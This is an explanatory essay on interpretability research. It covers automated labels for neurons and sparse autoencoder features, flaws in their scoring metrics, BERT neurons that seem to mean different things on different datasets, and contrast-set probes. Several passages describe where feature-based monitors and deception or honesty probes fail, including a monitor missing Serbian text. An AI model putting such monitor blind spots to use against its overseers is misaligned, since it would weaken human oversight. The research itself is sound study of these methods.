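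Recent labelling methods mix top-activating examples with weaker ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure that gives the labelling model up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the feature's range of nonzero activations. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes documents that do not activate the feature. The model that checks the label must predict how strongly each document activates the feature, which tests the label at every level of activation.

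### Estimating how much else a unit responds to

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem. Some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, respond to different pictures of one celebrity and to none of about 100 other pictures. Researchers cannot show a patient everything the patient would recognise, so these responses do not establish that such a neuron represents that person. *A theory of the brain* mentions one neuron that responded to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but not to other landmarks, and another that responded to a spider and a snake but not to other animals.

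Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many untested things these neurons respond to. Let a be the share of all familiar things that activate a neuron. If every value of a is equally likely beforehand, and the neuron responds to s out of S pictures, the probability of each value is proportional to

aˢ × (1 − a)ˢ′, where s′ = S − s

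If a neuron responds to one picture in 100, the most likely share of all things that it responds to is 1%. The researchers extended the method to groups of neurons recorded together, which let them include neurons that responded to none of the pictures. They applied it to 1,425 neurons from 11 patients, who saw about 88 pictures per session, and estimated an average share of 0.54%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 things, each neuron responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

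A neuron that responds to many things can seem to respond to only one when researchers test it on a small sample. If a neuron responds to 50 out of 10,000 things, or 0.5%, and researchers show it pictures of 88 of the 10,000 at random, it has a 64% chance (0.995⁸⁸) of responding to none and a 28% chance of responding to exactly one. Among the neurons that respond at all, about four in five would therefore respond to a single picture.

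The estimate could be too high. Many neurons near an electrode stay silent throughout a session, so researchers never count them, and the pictures showed things the patients knew well, which may produce more responses. The estimate could also be too low, because the calculation assumes that every recorded neuron takes part in representing objects. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive neurons, the average rose to 0.9%. They also considered that the neurons might signal recent or familiar things, in which case each might respond to only a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking.

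The same approach works for a network. If a unit responds to 3 out of 500 topics picked at random, a rough estimate is that it responds to 120 out of 20,000. Making this estimate requires counting the inputs that did not activate the unit, which a list of top examples leaves out. Researchers can also run a network on far more inputs than a patient can look at, so they can check much of the estimate directly.

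### Labels written by language models

People can't read examples for every unit in a large model. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 wrote each label from five top-activating excerpts of 64 tokens. Given only the label, it then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. Each label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

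Most labels scored poorly. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that about 1,000 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, while Huang and colleagues counted 1,700. Either figure is less than 1% of the total. Feldhus and Kopf also point out that the score depends on a second opaque model, so a high score could reflect that model's skill at spotting patterns as well as the quality of the label.

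A label can also score highly despite an obvious mistake. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The scoring set held five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. The top five all contain "2000", so the label can get a perfect score unless a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of catching the mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

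### The audit of the GPT-2 XL labels

Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the labels that had scored at least 0.8. In what they call the observational mode, they tested which texts activate each neuron. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the passages fit the label.

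The F1 score combines the two percentages given earlier: how often strings that fit the label activated the neuron, and how often strings that activated the neuron fit the label. A perfect label scores 1, and the average was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels contained some information about their neurons. But labels with higher original scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 labels had original scores between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes a correlation harder to detect.

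Some labels were too vague to grade. More than 30% of the labels in the full collection contained the phrase "related to". One read "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include all Italian food or only pizza ingredients.

In the intervention mode, the researchers tested whether neurons affect the model's output as their labels suggest. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers can run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record a neuron's activation, and copy it into the run about 2023. If that neuron encodes the year, the model should answer 2001.

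Researchers tested groups of neurons whose labels mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming capital cities. Neurons picked by their labels changed the answers about as often as neurons picked at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons picked because their activations closely followed the relevant words had a much larger effect. The model therefore did contain neurons that mattered for the tasks, but the labels were a poor guide to them.

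Some of the labels could still be correct despite these results. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, which suggests that GPT-2 XL spreads such information over many neurons. A neuron could respond to years, as labelled, and still have little effect on its own. Feldhus and Kopf nevertheless regard tests of the output as the most rigorous kind, and note that most automated metrics still measure only correlation.

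### Current metrics and scores

The audit covers labels that GPT-4 wrote in 2023, and labelling methods have since improved. For example, Tigges and colleagues had agents experiment on neurons before describing them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar process for sparse autoencoder features, in which an agent proposes a label, tests it and revises it after criticism.

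Researchers now use several metrics besides simulation, the name for Bills and colleagues' method of predicting activations. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four:

| Metric | What the scoring model does with the label | How researchers compute the score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token | Correlation with the real activations; 0 is chance |
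| Detection | Decides whether a passage activates the feature | AUROC; 0.5 is chance |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether marked tokens in a passage fit the label | AUROC over tokens; 0.5 is chance |
| Purity | Grades ordinary passages as 0, 1 or 2 for how well they fit | How consistently the fitting passages have the highest activations |

For features from Pythia-160M, a small language model, average simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of text, and average detection scores from 0.66 to 0.69. The scores of individual features, however, changed a lot. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a different random set of activating examples from the same collection, the top ten features by simulation, detection or purity score overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as expected by chance. For simulation, the choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation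 in scores, and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7%. Rewording the labels made much less difference, except in fuzzing.

How researchers build test items can also make a score hard to interpret. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. Language models had judged the labels of 500 features from GPT-2 small with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on activating and inactive examples) of 0.838. Chen found that a simple rule could score 0.969 without using the labels or the text.

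The rule counts marked tokens. In activating examples, the software marks only tokens with fairly high activations, an average of 1.9 per example. In inactive examples, it marks a fixed number of random tokens, and it sets that number by counting every active token in the activating examples, including weakly active ones. Inactive examples therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average. The rule requires the number of marks in the inactive examples, but a version that uses only the unlabelled marks still scored 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

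The language models were not necessarily counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the items so that the marks gave no clue to the answer, the score of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features are wrong. But if a rule that ignores the label can score 0.969, a score of 0.838 is not by itself evidence that the label is good. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best such rule next to every label's score, and checking that scores fall when researchers shuffle the labels between features.

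Simulation can pass this check. On new passages without the usual cues, a commercial model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 when given the real labels of 49 features and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, using GPT-4's original labels, Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4 averaged 0.160. A prediction that gives every token its excerpt's true average activation would score 0.288. Simulation scores can therefore come largely from knowing which excerpts are the top ones, and be little evidence of which words matter within them. The simulation figures come from different models, features and passages, so they do not show which labelling method is best.

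These metrics cannot detect failures on kinds of text that the test leaves out. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether features respond to the same meaning in different languages. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne took 300 sentences and selected features in the language model Gemma-3-27B that had labels describing meaning and were active on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase.

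If those labels are right, the features should also respond to the Serbian versions. They missed the Serbian versions up to four times as often as an English paraphrase, and missed Serbian in Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as Serbian in Latin script. Karne selected features that responded to the English sentences, which may exaggerate the gap between English and Serbian but does not affect the comparison between the two scripts. A monitor that relies on a feature labelled "violent content" could therefore miss violent content in Serbian, and its users could not tell this from the label.

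### Gaps between neighbouring features

Some errors become visible only when a researcher compares two features. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a visual tool for finding these errors and tried it on 16,384 sparse autoencoder features from the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, the tool shows activating examples from four levels of activation, labels by three language models, and three scores for each label.

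An expert first compares pairs of features with similar directions to see whether each pair splits one concept arbitrarily. The expert then judges whether the labels of the remaining features fit their examples. If a label does not fit, the expert decides whether it omits a pattern in the spelling, omits a pattern in the context, or fails because the feature has no clear pattern. A classifier trained on these decisions then classifies the features that the expert has not examined.

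One expert compared two features. Feature 13143 was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 was active only on "state". Feature 13143 appeared to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", an arbitrary exception. The tool showed eight examples of each feature, so this evidence is only suggestive. Running feature 13143 on sentences containing "state" would show whether the exception is real.

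The labels of both features described their examples accurately, so scoring each feature alone can miss the gap. Suppose a detection test for feature 13143 uses 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones, and one of the inactive passages contains "state". The label "words beginning with sta" wrongly predicts that this passage will activate the feature, but this mistake lowers accuracy by only one percentage point.

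David Chanin and colleagues named this kind of gap feature absorption. A general feature stops responding to some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature responds to them instead. Absorption is related to feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder divides one concept among several features. Splitting can be harmless, for example when a feature for mathematics becomes one for algebra and one for geometry.

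The penalty on large activations in a sparse autoencoder's training can make a feature for words beginning with "sta" inactive on the word "state". Suppose the model represents "state" as the sum of two directions at right angles, one for words beginning with "sta" and one for "state" itself, each with length 1. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. If the "state" feature instead points along the sum of the two directions, it can represent the word alone with an activation of √2, or about 1.4. The reconstruction is just as accurate and the penalty is smaller, so training favours this solution.

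It is unclear how common such gaps are. In the three experts' sessions in DECODE, only 18 to 57 of the 16,384 features were attributed to arbitrary splits, while 45% to 51% were categorised as well explained and 43% to 46% as having no clear pattern. However, the classifier assigned most of these categories, and it was unreliable. One of the researchers later checked 233 features with help from a language model. On these features, the experts' own decisions had average F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65 across the categories, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier. A method that used only automatic scores put 58% of the features with no clear pattern in the well-explained category.

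Reducing absorption does not necessarily improve label scores. *C²R* (2026) presents a way to train sparse autoencoders that reduces both splitting and absorption, but reports no significant effect on automated interpretability scores. The test used 15 unseen examples per feature, which would rarely include the exceptions that absorption creates.

Better-chosen inactive examples could reveal these gaps. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests labels on random passages and also on passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For feature 13143, these could include passages where feature 13256 is active on "state". The label "words beginning with sta" would wrongly predict that feature 13143 is active on all of them.

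## One unit, different datasets, different apparent meanings

The top-activating sentences for BERT's neuron 221 suggested song titles in one collection of text and dates in another. When Bolukbasi and colleagues tried sentences from novels, those that activated the neuron most described characters handling objects, such as taking a business card out of a pocket or speaking into a walkie-talkie. They then tested whether the apparent meanings of other neurons also change between datasets.

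### The BERT experiment

The researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections: 164,246 from the question-and-answer website Quora, 58,645 from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, 203,736 from general Wikipedia text and 198,085 from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's activations at a special token that BERT adds to the start of every input, which researchers often use as a summary of the whole sentence. They treated each position in the resulting list of 768 numbers as a neuron.

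The researchers picked neurons at random and, for each neuron, found the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most. They did the same for random directions, which combine all 768 neurons with random weights. Two annotators then read each set of ten sentences and recorded any pattern, such as similar length or a shared phrase. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether a set contained the top ten sentences or ten random ones.

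| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

When there was a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons, 6.9 for random directions and about 5 for random sentences. The patterns also differed between collections, with each neuron having an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four, even after the researchers merged descriptions with the same meaning.

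The result for random directions most undermines the usual way of labelling units. Random directions gave patterns about as often as neurons did, even though training did not choose their weights and there is no particular reason to expect the network to use them. A pattern in the top ten is therefore not evidence that a researcher has found something the network uses. As in the golden retriever example, we can express this as a likelihood ratio, which here is 0.80 / 0.82, or about 1. If the researchers had tested only neurons, they could have concluded that each neuron represents several properties and that each collection brings out a different one.

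A random direction can carry some information because it overlaps slightly with many directions that represent something. A label based on its top ten sentences may predict which other sentences in the same collection activate it strongly, but this does not show that the direction has a special role in the network.

### Why arbitrary directions give orderly lists

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. The first is that each collection occupies its own region of activation space. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, the four collections formed separate clusters, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection. The top sentences from Quora and Wikipedia therefore come from different regions for any direction a researcher chooses.

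The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours. A made-up example with two neurons and two clusters of sentences in each collection illustrates this. The neuron in the third column has weights (1, 0), and the arbitrary direction in the last column has weights (−0.6, 0.8).

| Cluster | Activations | Score on the neuron | Score on the arbitrary direction |
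|---|---|---|---|
| Quora, questions about songs | (4, 3) | 4 | 0 |
| Quora, questions about maths | (−3, 4) | −3 | 5 |
| Wikipedia, dated events | (5, −2) | 5 | −4.6 |
| Wikipedia, census figures | (−4, −3) | −4 | 0 |

A researcher would label the neuron "songs" from the Quora sentences and "dates" from the Wikipedia sentences. They would label the arbitrary direction "maths" and "census figures". All four lists would look orderly, although neither set of weights is related to these subjects.

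To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the similarities among a direction's top ten sentences with those between each of these sentences and its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. If the pattern comes from a cluster, the two sets of similarities should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance overall (p = 0.0004), but it could be in two of the four collections taken separately. The researchers concluded that the patterns come primarily from such clusters. Both averages are close to zero, so it would be safer to say that clusters contribute to the patterns.

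Different datasets still suggested different meanings when the researchers removed the 1% or 10% of sentences furthest from the rest. These unusual sentences were another possible cause of the effect. The most distant 1% of Quora sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

The third cause is that people see patterns that are not there. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 in 40. At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 52% of the random sets, so a researcher who reads a list without random lists for comparison can easily be misled.

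Combining the collections would not solve the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations in two collections and found that they overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one collection activated the neuron more strongly than every top sentence from the other, so a combined top ten would leave out one collection and the researcher would never see the second pattern.

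### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways BERT might represent a concept. A global concept has a direction that leads to more and more sentences with the concept from any starting point. A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction of its own. If maths is a local concept, for example, sentences about maths lie close together, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

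They looked for the first two kinds by counting words. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences in a collection by activation, split them into five equal groups, and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Counts in random order would rise or fall steadily across all five groups 1.7% of the time. In single collections, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four collections.

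That 1.9% is probably not a coincidence. If the trends in the four collections were unrelated, they would all go the same way in only one pair in eight, but they did in more than three quarters of these pairs. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions. These trends most often involved very common tokens, such as "can", "is", "are" and "was", and few people reading ten sentences would think to describe them by how often they use "is".

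The ten sentences that most strongly activate a direction can also hide a global concept. If the direction combines ten global concepts, each sentence may show a different one, and the reader will see no pattern.

### How far the BERT result reaches

The study covered one model from 2018 and mainly its last layer. The researchers believed the same thing happens in earlier layers, but they had checked only two of them, informally. The annotators judged 25 sets of sentences for neurons, five to eight from each collection. With samples this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 10 or 15 percentage points between neurons and random directions.

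The BERT study also used "neuron" differently from recent papers. Each layer of most language models contains a block called an MLP, which computes a long list of numbers and passes each one separately through a nonlinear function. Tigges and colleagues call these numbers neurons. The MLP adds its results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. The BERT study's neurons are positions in a layer's output, which is much closer to the residual stream.

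This may explain why those neurons did no better than random directions. If someone rotated the axes of the residual stream and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, the model would behave in nearly the same way, so the individual axes have no special status. MLP neurons do have special status, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models near full capacity to pack extra properties into the residual stream but not into MLP neurons, partly because doing so everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, the BERT result could be correct and still reveal little about MLP neurons.

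### Features that carry over from text to images

The BERT labels failed on a different collection of text, but some newer features keep their apparent meaning on a different type of input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. The autoencoders learned only from text, but some of their features also responded to images of the same thing. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, for the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in each of the languages they show, including Japanese, Russian and Greek.

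Some features responded to both abstract and concrete forms of a concept, such as a discussion of security vulnerabilities and code that contains them. These inputs share few words, so a label based on wording would not predict the response.

Templeton and colleagues used new inputs to correct a label that was too narrow. A feature responded to a Python program in which the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt", so it might have detected typing errors in general, errors in Python, or typing errors in code. It also responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not to typing errors in English prose. It responded to code that divided by zero too, even though nothing in that code was misspelled. They concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

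The researchers chose the bridge feature and three others for detailed study because these had straightforward meanings, and they said the four were not representative. They used a language model to rate how well each feature's activations fitted its label. The strongest activations were rated as fitting well, but the ratings fell as activations became weaker. For example, the bridge feature seems to activate weakly on other landmarks in San Francisco.

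They also had trouble measuring how often a feature responds to everything its label covers, since it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. The Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check. Later work found features that miss examples their labels cover, such as Serbian sentences in Karne's study. The bridge feature therefore shows that a feature can respond to the same concept in other languages and in images, but not how many features do.

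### The 2026 case for neurons

Templeton and colleagues also compared sparse autoencoder features with MLP neurons. When they inspected 50 of each, the neurons seemed much harder to interpret and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. An automated comparison of 100 each also favoured the features. Several 2026 papers argue that neurons are better than this suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders.

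Cammarata estimates that 90% of neurons have one main job, based on what the essay calls "preliminary audits". About another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also revisits a well-known neuron in an image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share. If so, a researcher with only cat pictures would label it "cat" and one with only car pictures would label it "car", although "V shape" would describe both responses.

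Someone might find a similar explanation that connects songs, dates and characters handling objects in BERT, but the results for random directions make one less necessary. Clusters in the data would produce several lists even if the lists had nothing in common.

Shone and Dunlap list the BERT study among the reasons why researchers moved away from neurons. They respond by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output. Each MLP neuron adds its activation multiplied by a list of weights that is the same for every input. A description of that list therefore depends less on the probing set than a description of the inputs that activate the neuron does. They used this approach to make sense of the neuron that pushes the model towards "John", which is activated by inputs that look unrelated.

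Researchers still need varied examples. Shone and Dunlap's figure of about 1% or less for neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once could differ for other inputs. Anyone who uses a neuron to detect harmful text also needs to know which inputs activate it, which the fixed list alone does not show.

The Goodfire results also depend on the choice of text. Tigges and colleagues had a language model write passages based on their neuron descriptions, and the passages activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence than matching a description to existing examples, because the new passages were not chosen from the collection. But a passage that strongly activates a neuron does not show what else activates it. Tigges and colleagues also describe a "Colorado" neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode. In a collection of weather reports, examples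 of the rare mode could fill the top of the list of activating passages and suggest a different label.

testingthewaters asked Goodfire which prompts and documents its conclusions rest on. The BERT result suggests a further request, which is to report how well each description works in each type of text separately. A description that is 95% accurate overall could still fail completely on a type of text that makes up 2% of the test.

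The way a model routes its inputs can also make neurons look cleaner than they are. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many groups of neurons, so each neuron receives only a selection of the text. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that the neurons in two such models appeared unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens the router sent them. The neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, so much of the selectivity in those two models came from the grouping. inneratom-ai has not yet checked the Goodfire model, where the choice of group depends much less on what the token is.

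inneratom-ai also examined the claim that only a few neurons matter at a time. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in their model's selected groups of neurons, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 open models and counted how many neurons each one had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear label, a person trying to explain one prediction of the largest model may have to consider hundreds of thousands of them.

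Other researchers have questioned how much the essay establishes. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could name what most neurons respond to without knowing how those neurons work together to produce an answer.

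### Structure that comes from the data

A sparse autoencoder can find a real pattern in the data that plays no part in the network's calculations, because the activations it learns from reflect patterns in the inputs whether or not the network uses those patterns.

Suppose a network stores colour in one direction and shape in another at right angles to it, and its later layers read the two separately. Red balls, red cubes, blue balls and blue cubes are equally common in its inputs. An autoencoder could learn one feature for each colour and one for each shape, or one for each combination, such as red balls. As with feature absorption, the penalty on large total activation favours one feature per combination. The red-ball feature's top examples would all show red balls, and the label "red ball" would predict its activations perfectly, although no later layer uses that combination.

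Researchers can test for this problem by applying the method to a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version was the normal trained model. In others, they replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, or used the model as it was before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with new random numbers in place of each token, so that the same word had a different input every time.

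A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels with the fuzzing test. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control's scores were near chance. In many cases the autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as accurately as those of trained ones. The trained and random versions' scores differed more in smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

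A random network can produce features that are easy to label because its weights stay fixed. The word "Tuesday" gets similar activations each time it appears, so an autoencoder can learn a direction for it, and the label "Tuesday" will be accurate. The feature reflects the input rather than anything the network has learned. The control removes the consistency between appearances of the same word, and the scores fall.

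Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If p is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on each token, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the average entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way, so their features kept responding to only one or a few tokens. But entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, since a feature that responds equally to eight unrelated words also has an entropy of 3.

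Trained networks may therefore contain more than random ones despite the similar scores. Heap and colleagues say that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but that average label scores are not enough to identify those features. They also mention earlier work on chess, where sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. In language, many concepts already correspond to particular rare words, which may make it easier for a random network to score well.

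*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related test in which part of the autoencoder stays fixed at or near its random starting values. The resulting features were nearly as easy to interpret as those of fully trained autoencoders. In one version, random weights determined which inputs activated each feature, much like the random directions in BERT, and about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

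The features that respond to both text and images are harder to explain in this way. There is no reason to expect a network with random weights to give similar activations to a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and to its name in Greek, so the match probably comes from something Claude 3 Sonnet learned. This does not show that later layers use that direction. To test this, Templeton and colleagues changed the activations of some features. When they forced the code-error feature to a high value, the model produced an error message for a correct program. When they forced it to a large negative value on a program with a mistake, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the mistake. This is evidence that the model uses the feature, but the example was hand-picked, and Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether their features capture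 the model's computations.

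## Features defined by a contrast between two sets of examples

To build a probe, researchers first choose a property, such as honesty, and collect a contrast set, which is two groups of examples meant to differ in that property. They then look for a direction that separates the two groups' activations. With a sparse autoencoder, they find a feature first and then work out what it represents.

Researchers commonly find the direction in one of two ways. The simpler is to average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with average activations of (3, 1) for honest texts and (1, 2) for dishonest ones. The difference is (2, −1). A new text with activations (4, 1) scores 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and one with activations (1, 3) scores −1, so the first looks more honest. The other is to use the weights of a linear classifier, as in the earlier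 deception probe.

### What a difference of averages contains

Suppose that a layer's activations are a sum of property directions, as much current research assumes:

x = b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one property, and each s is 1 if the input has that property and 0 if it does not. Let p be the share of the first group that has a property and q the share of the second group. Subtracting the averages removes b and leaves

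(p₁ − q₁)d₁ + (p₂ − q₂)d₂ + …

A property that is equally common in both sets cancels out. Every other property remains in the contrast in proportion to how much its frequency differs between the sets, whether or not the researcher thought of it.

For example, suppose a network has a truth direction of length 1 and a compliance direction of length 2, which marks answers that follow the user's instructions. The two directions are at right angles. In the contrast set, every true answer complies and no false answer does, so the difference of averages is the sum of the two directions. Being true then adds 1 × 1 = 1 to an answer's score, and complying adds 2 × 2 = 4.

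| Answer | In the contrast set? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True and compliant | Yes | 5 |
| False and non-compliant | Yes | 0 |
| True and non-compliant | No | 1 |
| False and compliant | No | 4 |

The direction separates the contrast set perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. On the two kinds of answer missing from the set, it scores every false answer above every true one, for an AUROC of 0. Compliance affects the score four times as much as truth because the compliance direction is twice as long as the truth direction, and that length affects both the contrast direction and the activations it multiplies.

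A linear classifier has the same problem when the two properties always occur together. Training usually penalises large weights, and the smallest weights that separate the groups by a given margin also point along the sum of the two directions. The classifier therefore responds to both properties, like the unit that learned both colour and shape from red balls and blue cubes.

Taking the difference of averages and training a classifier can give different results when the contrast set includes exceptions. If 80% of the true answers comply and 20% of the false ones do, the difference of averages contains the whole truth direction and 0.6 of the compliance direction. A true, non-compliant answer then scores 1, while a false, compliant one scores 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The true answer ranks higher only if the gap in compliance rates is below 25 percentage points. A classifier trained on the same examples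 can do better because training reduces its weight on compliance to correct its errors on the exceptions.

*Contrastive Projection* (2026) notes that the difference between two items rarely corresponds to a single property. To check for unwanted properties, researchers can list the ones that might be involved, build a direction for each from its own groups of words, and measure how much of each the original difference contains. They can only measure the properties they list. Averaging over several comparison items that share only the intended contrast also reduces unwanted differences, which tend to cancel.

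### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used contrast sets to find directions in image networks. To find a direction for "striped", they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, fitted a linear classifier to the activations in one layer, and took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, which they called a concept activation vector. To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, they calculated the share of zebra pictures for which a small step along this vector would raise the network's zebra score.

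Any two groups of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and kept only the vectors that gave consistent results. This removes vectors that depend on which random pictures were chosen. But the example pictures, such as those of stripes, can stay the same in every run, so anything else they have in common can still affect the vector. When the researchers ranked pictures of stripes using a vector for "CEO", the top three all showed pinstripes, probably because CEOs often wear suits. They suggested using such rankings to find biases in the example pictures.

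In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested how similar the vectors for two properties are when the properties occur together to different degrees. They generated three sets of pictures of coloured shapes and trained a network on each. They compared the vectors for "red" and "triangle" by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. When all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common, the two vectors had no positive similarity. When triangles were the only red shapes, the vectors had a small positive similarity. When red and triangle always occurred together, the vectors were nearly as similar as two vectors for the same property.

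In the second version, the vectors suggested that the network used red to recognise striped triangles. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test pictures, so it probably did not rely on colour. The "red" vector seems to have partly represented triangles. Vectors for properties that exclude each other often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the "red" vector also represented "not blue and not green".

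The choice of comparison group can change a vector's meaning even if the examples of the property stay the same. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and built vectors for signs that doctors look for. The classifiers used to build the vectors were only 50% to 65% accurate when the comparison group was random skin pictures. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% with pictures that lacked the sign altogether, but vectors with opposite meanings often became the most similar to each other. The vector for regular blood vessel structures, for example, was more similar to the one for irregular structures than to any other vector.

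Nicolson and colleagues suggest that this happened because the vectors for the opposite concepts shared a comparison group. Regular and irregular structures both involve visible blood vessels, and the comparison pictures have none. By the derivation above, both differences therefore include the presence of visible vessels, which could outweigh whether the vessels are regular. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful results.

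### Honesty directions from pairs of instructions

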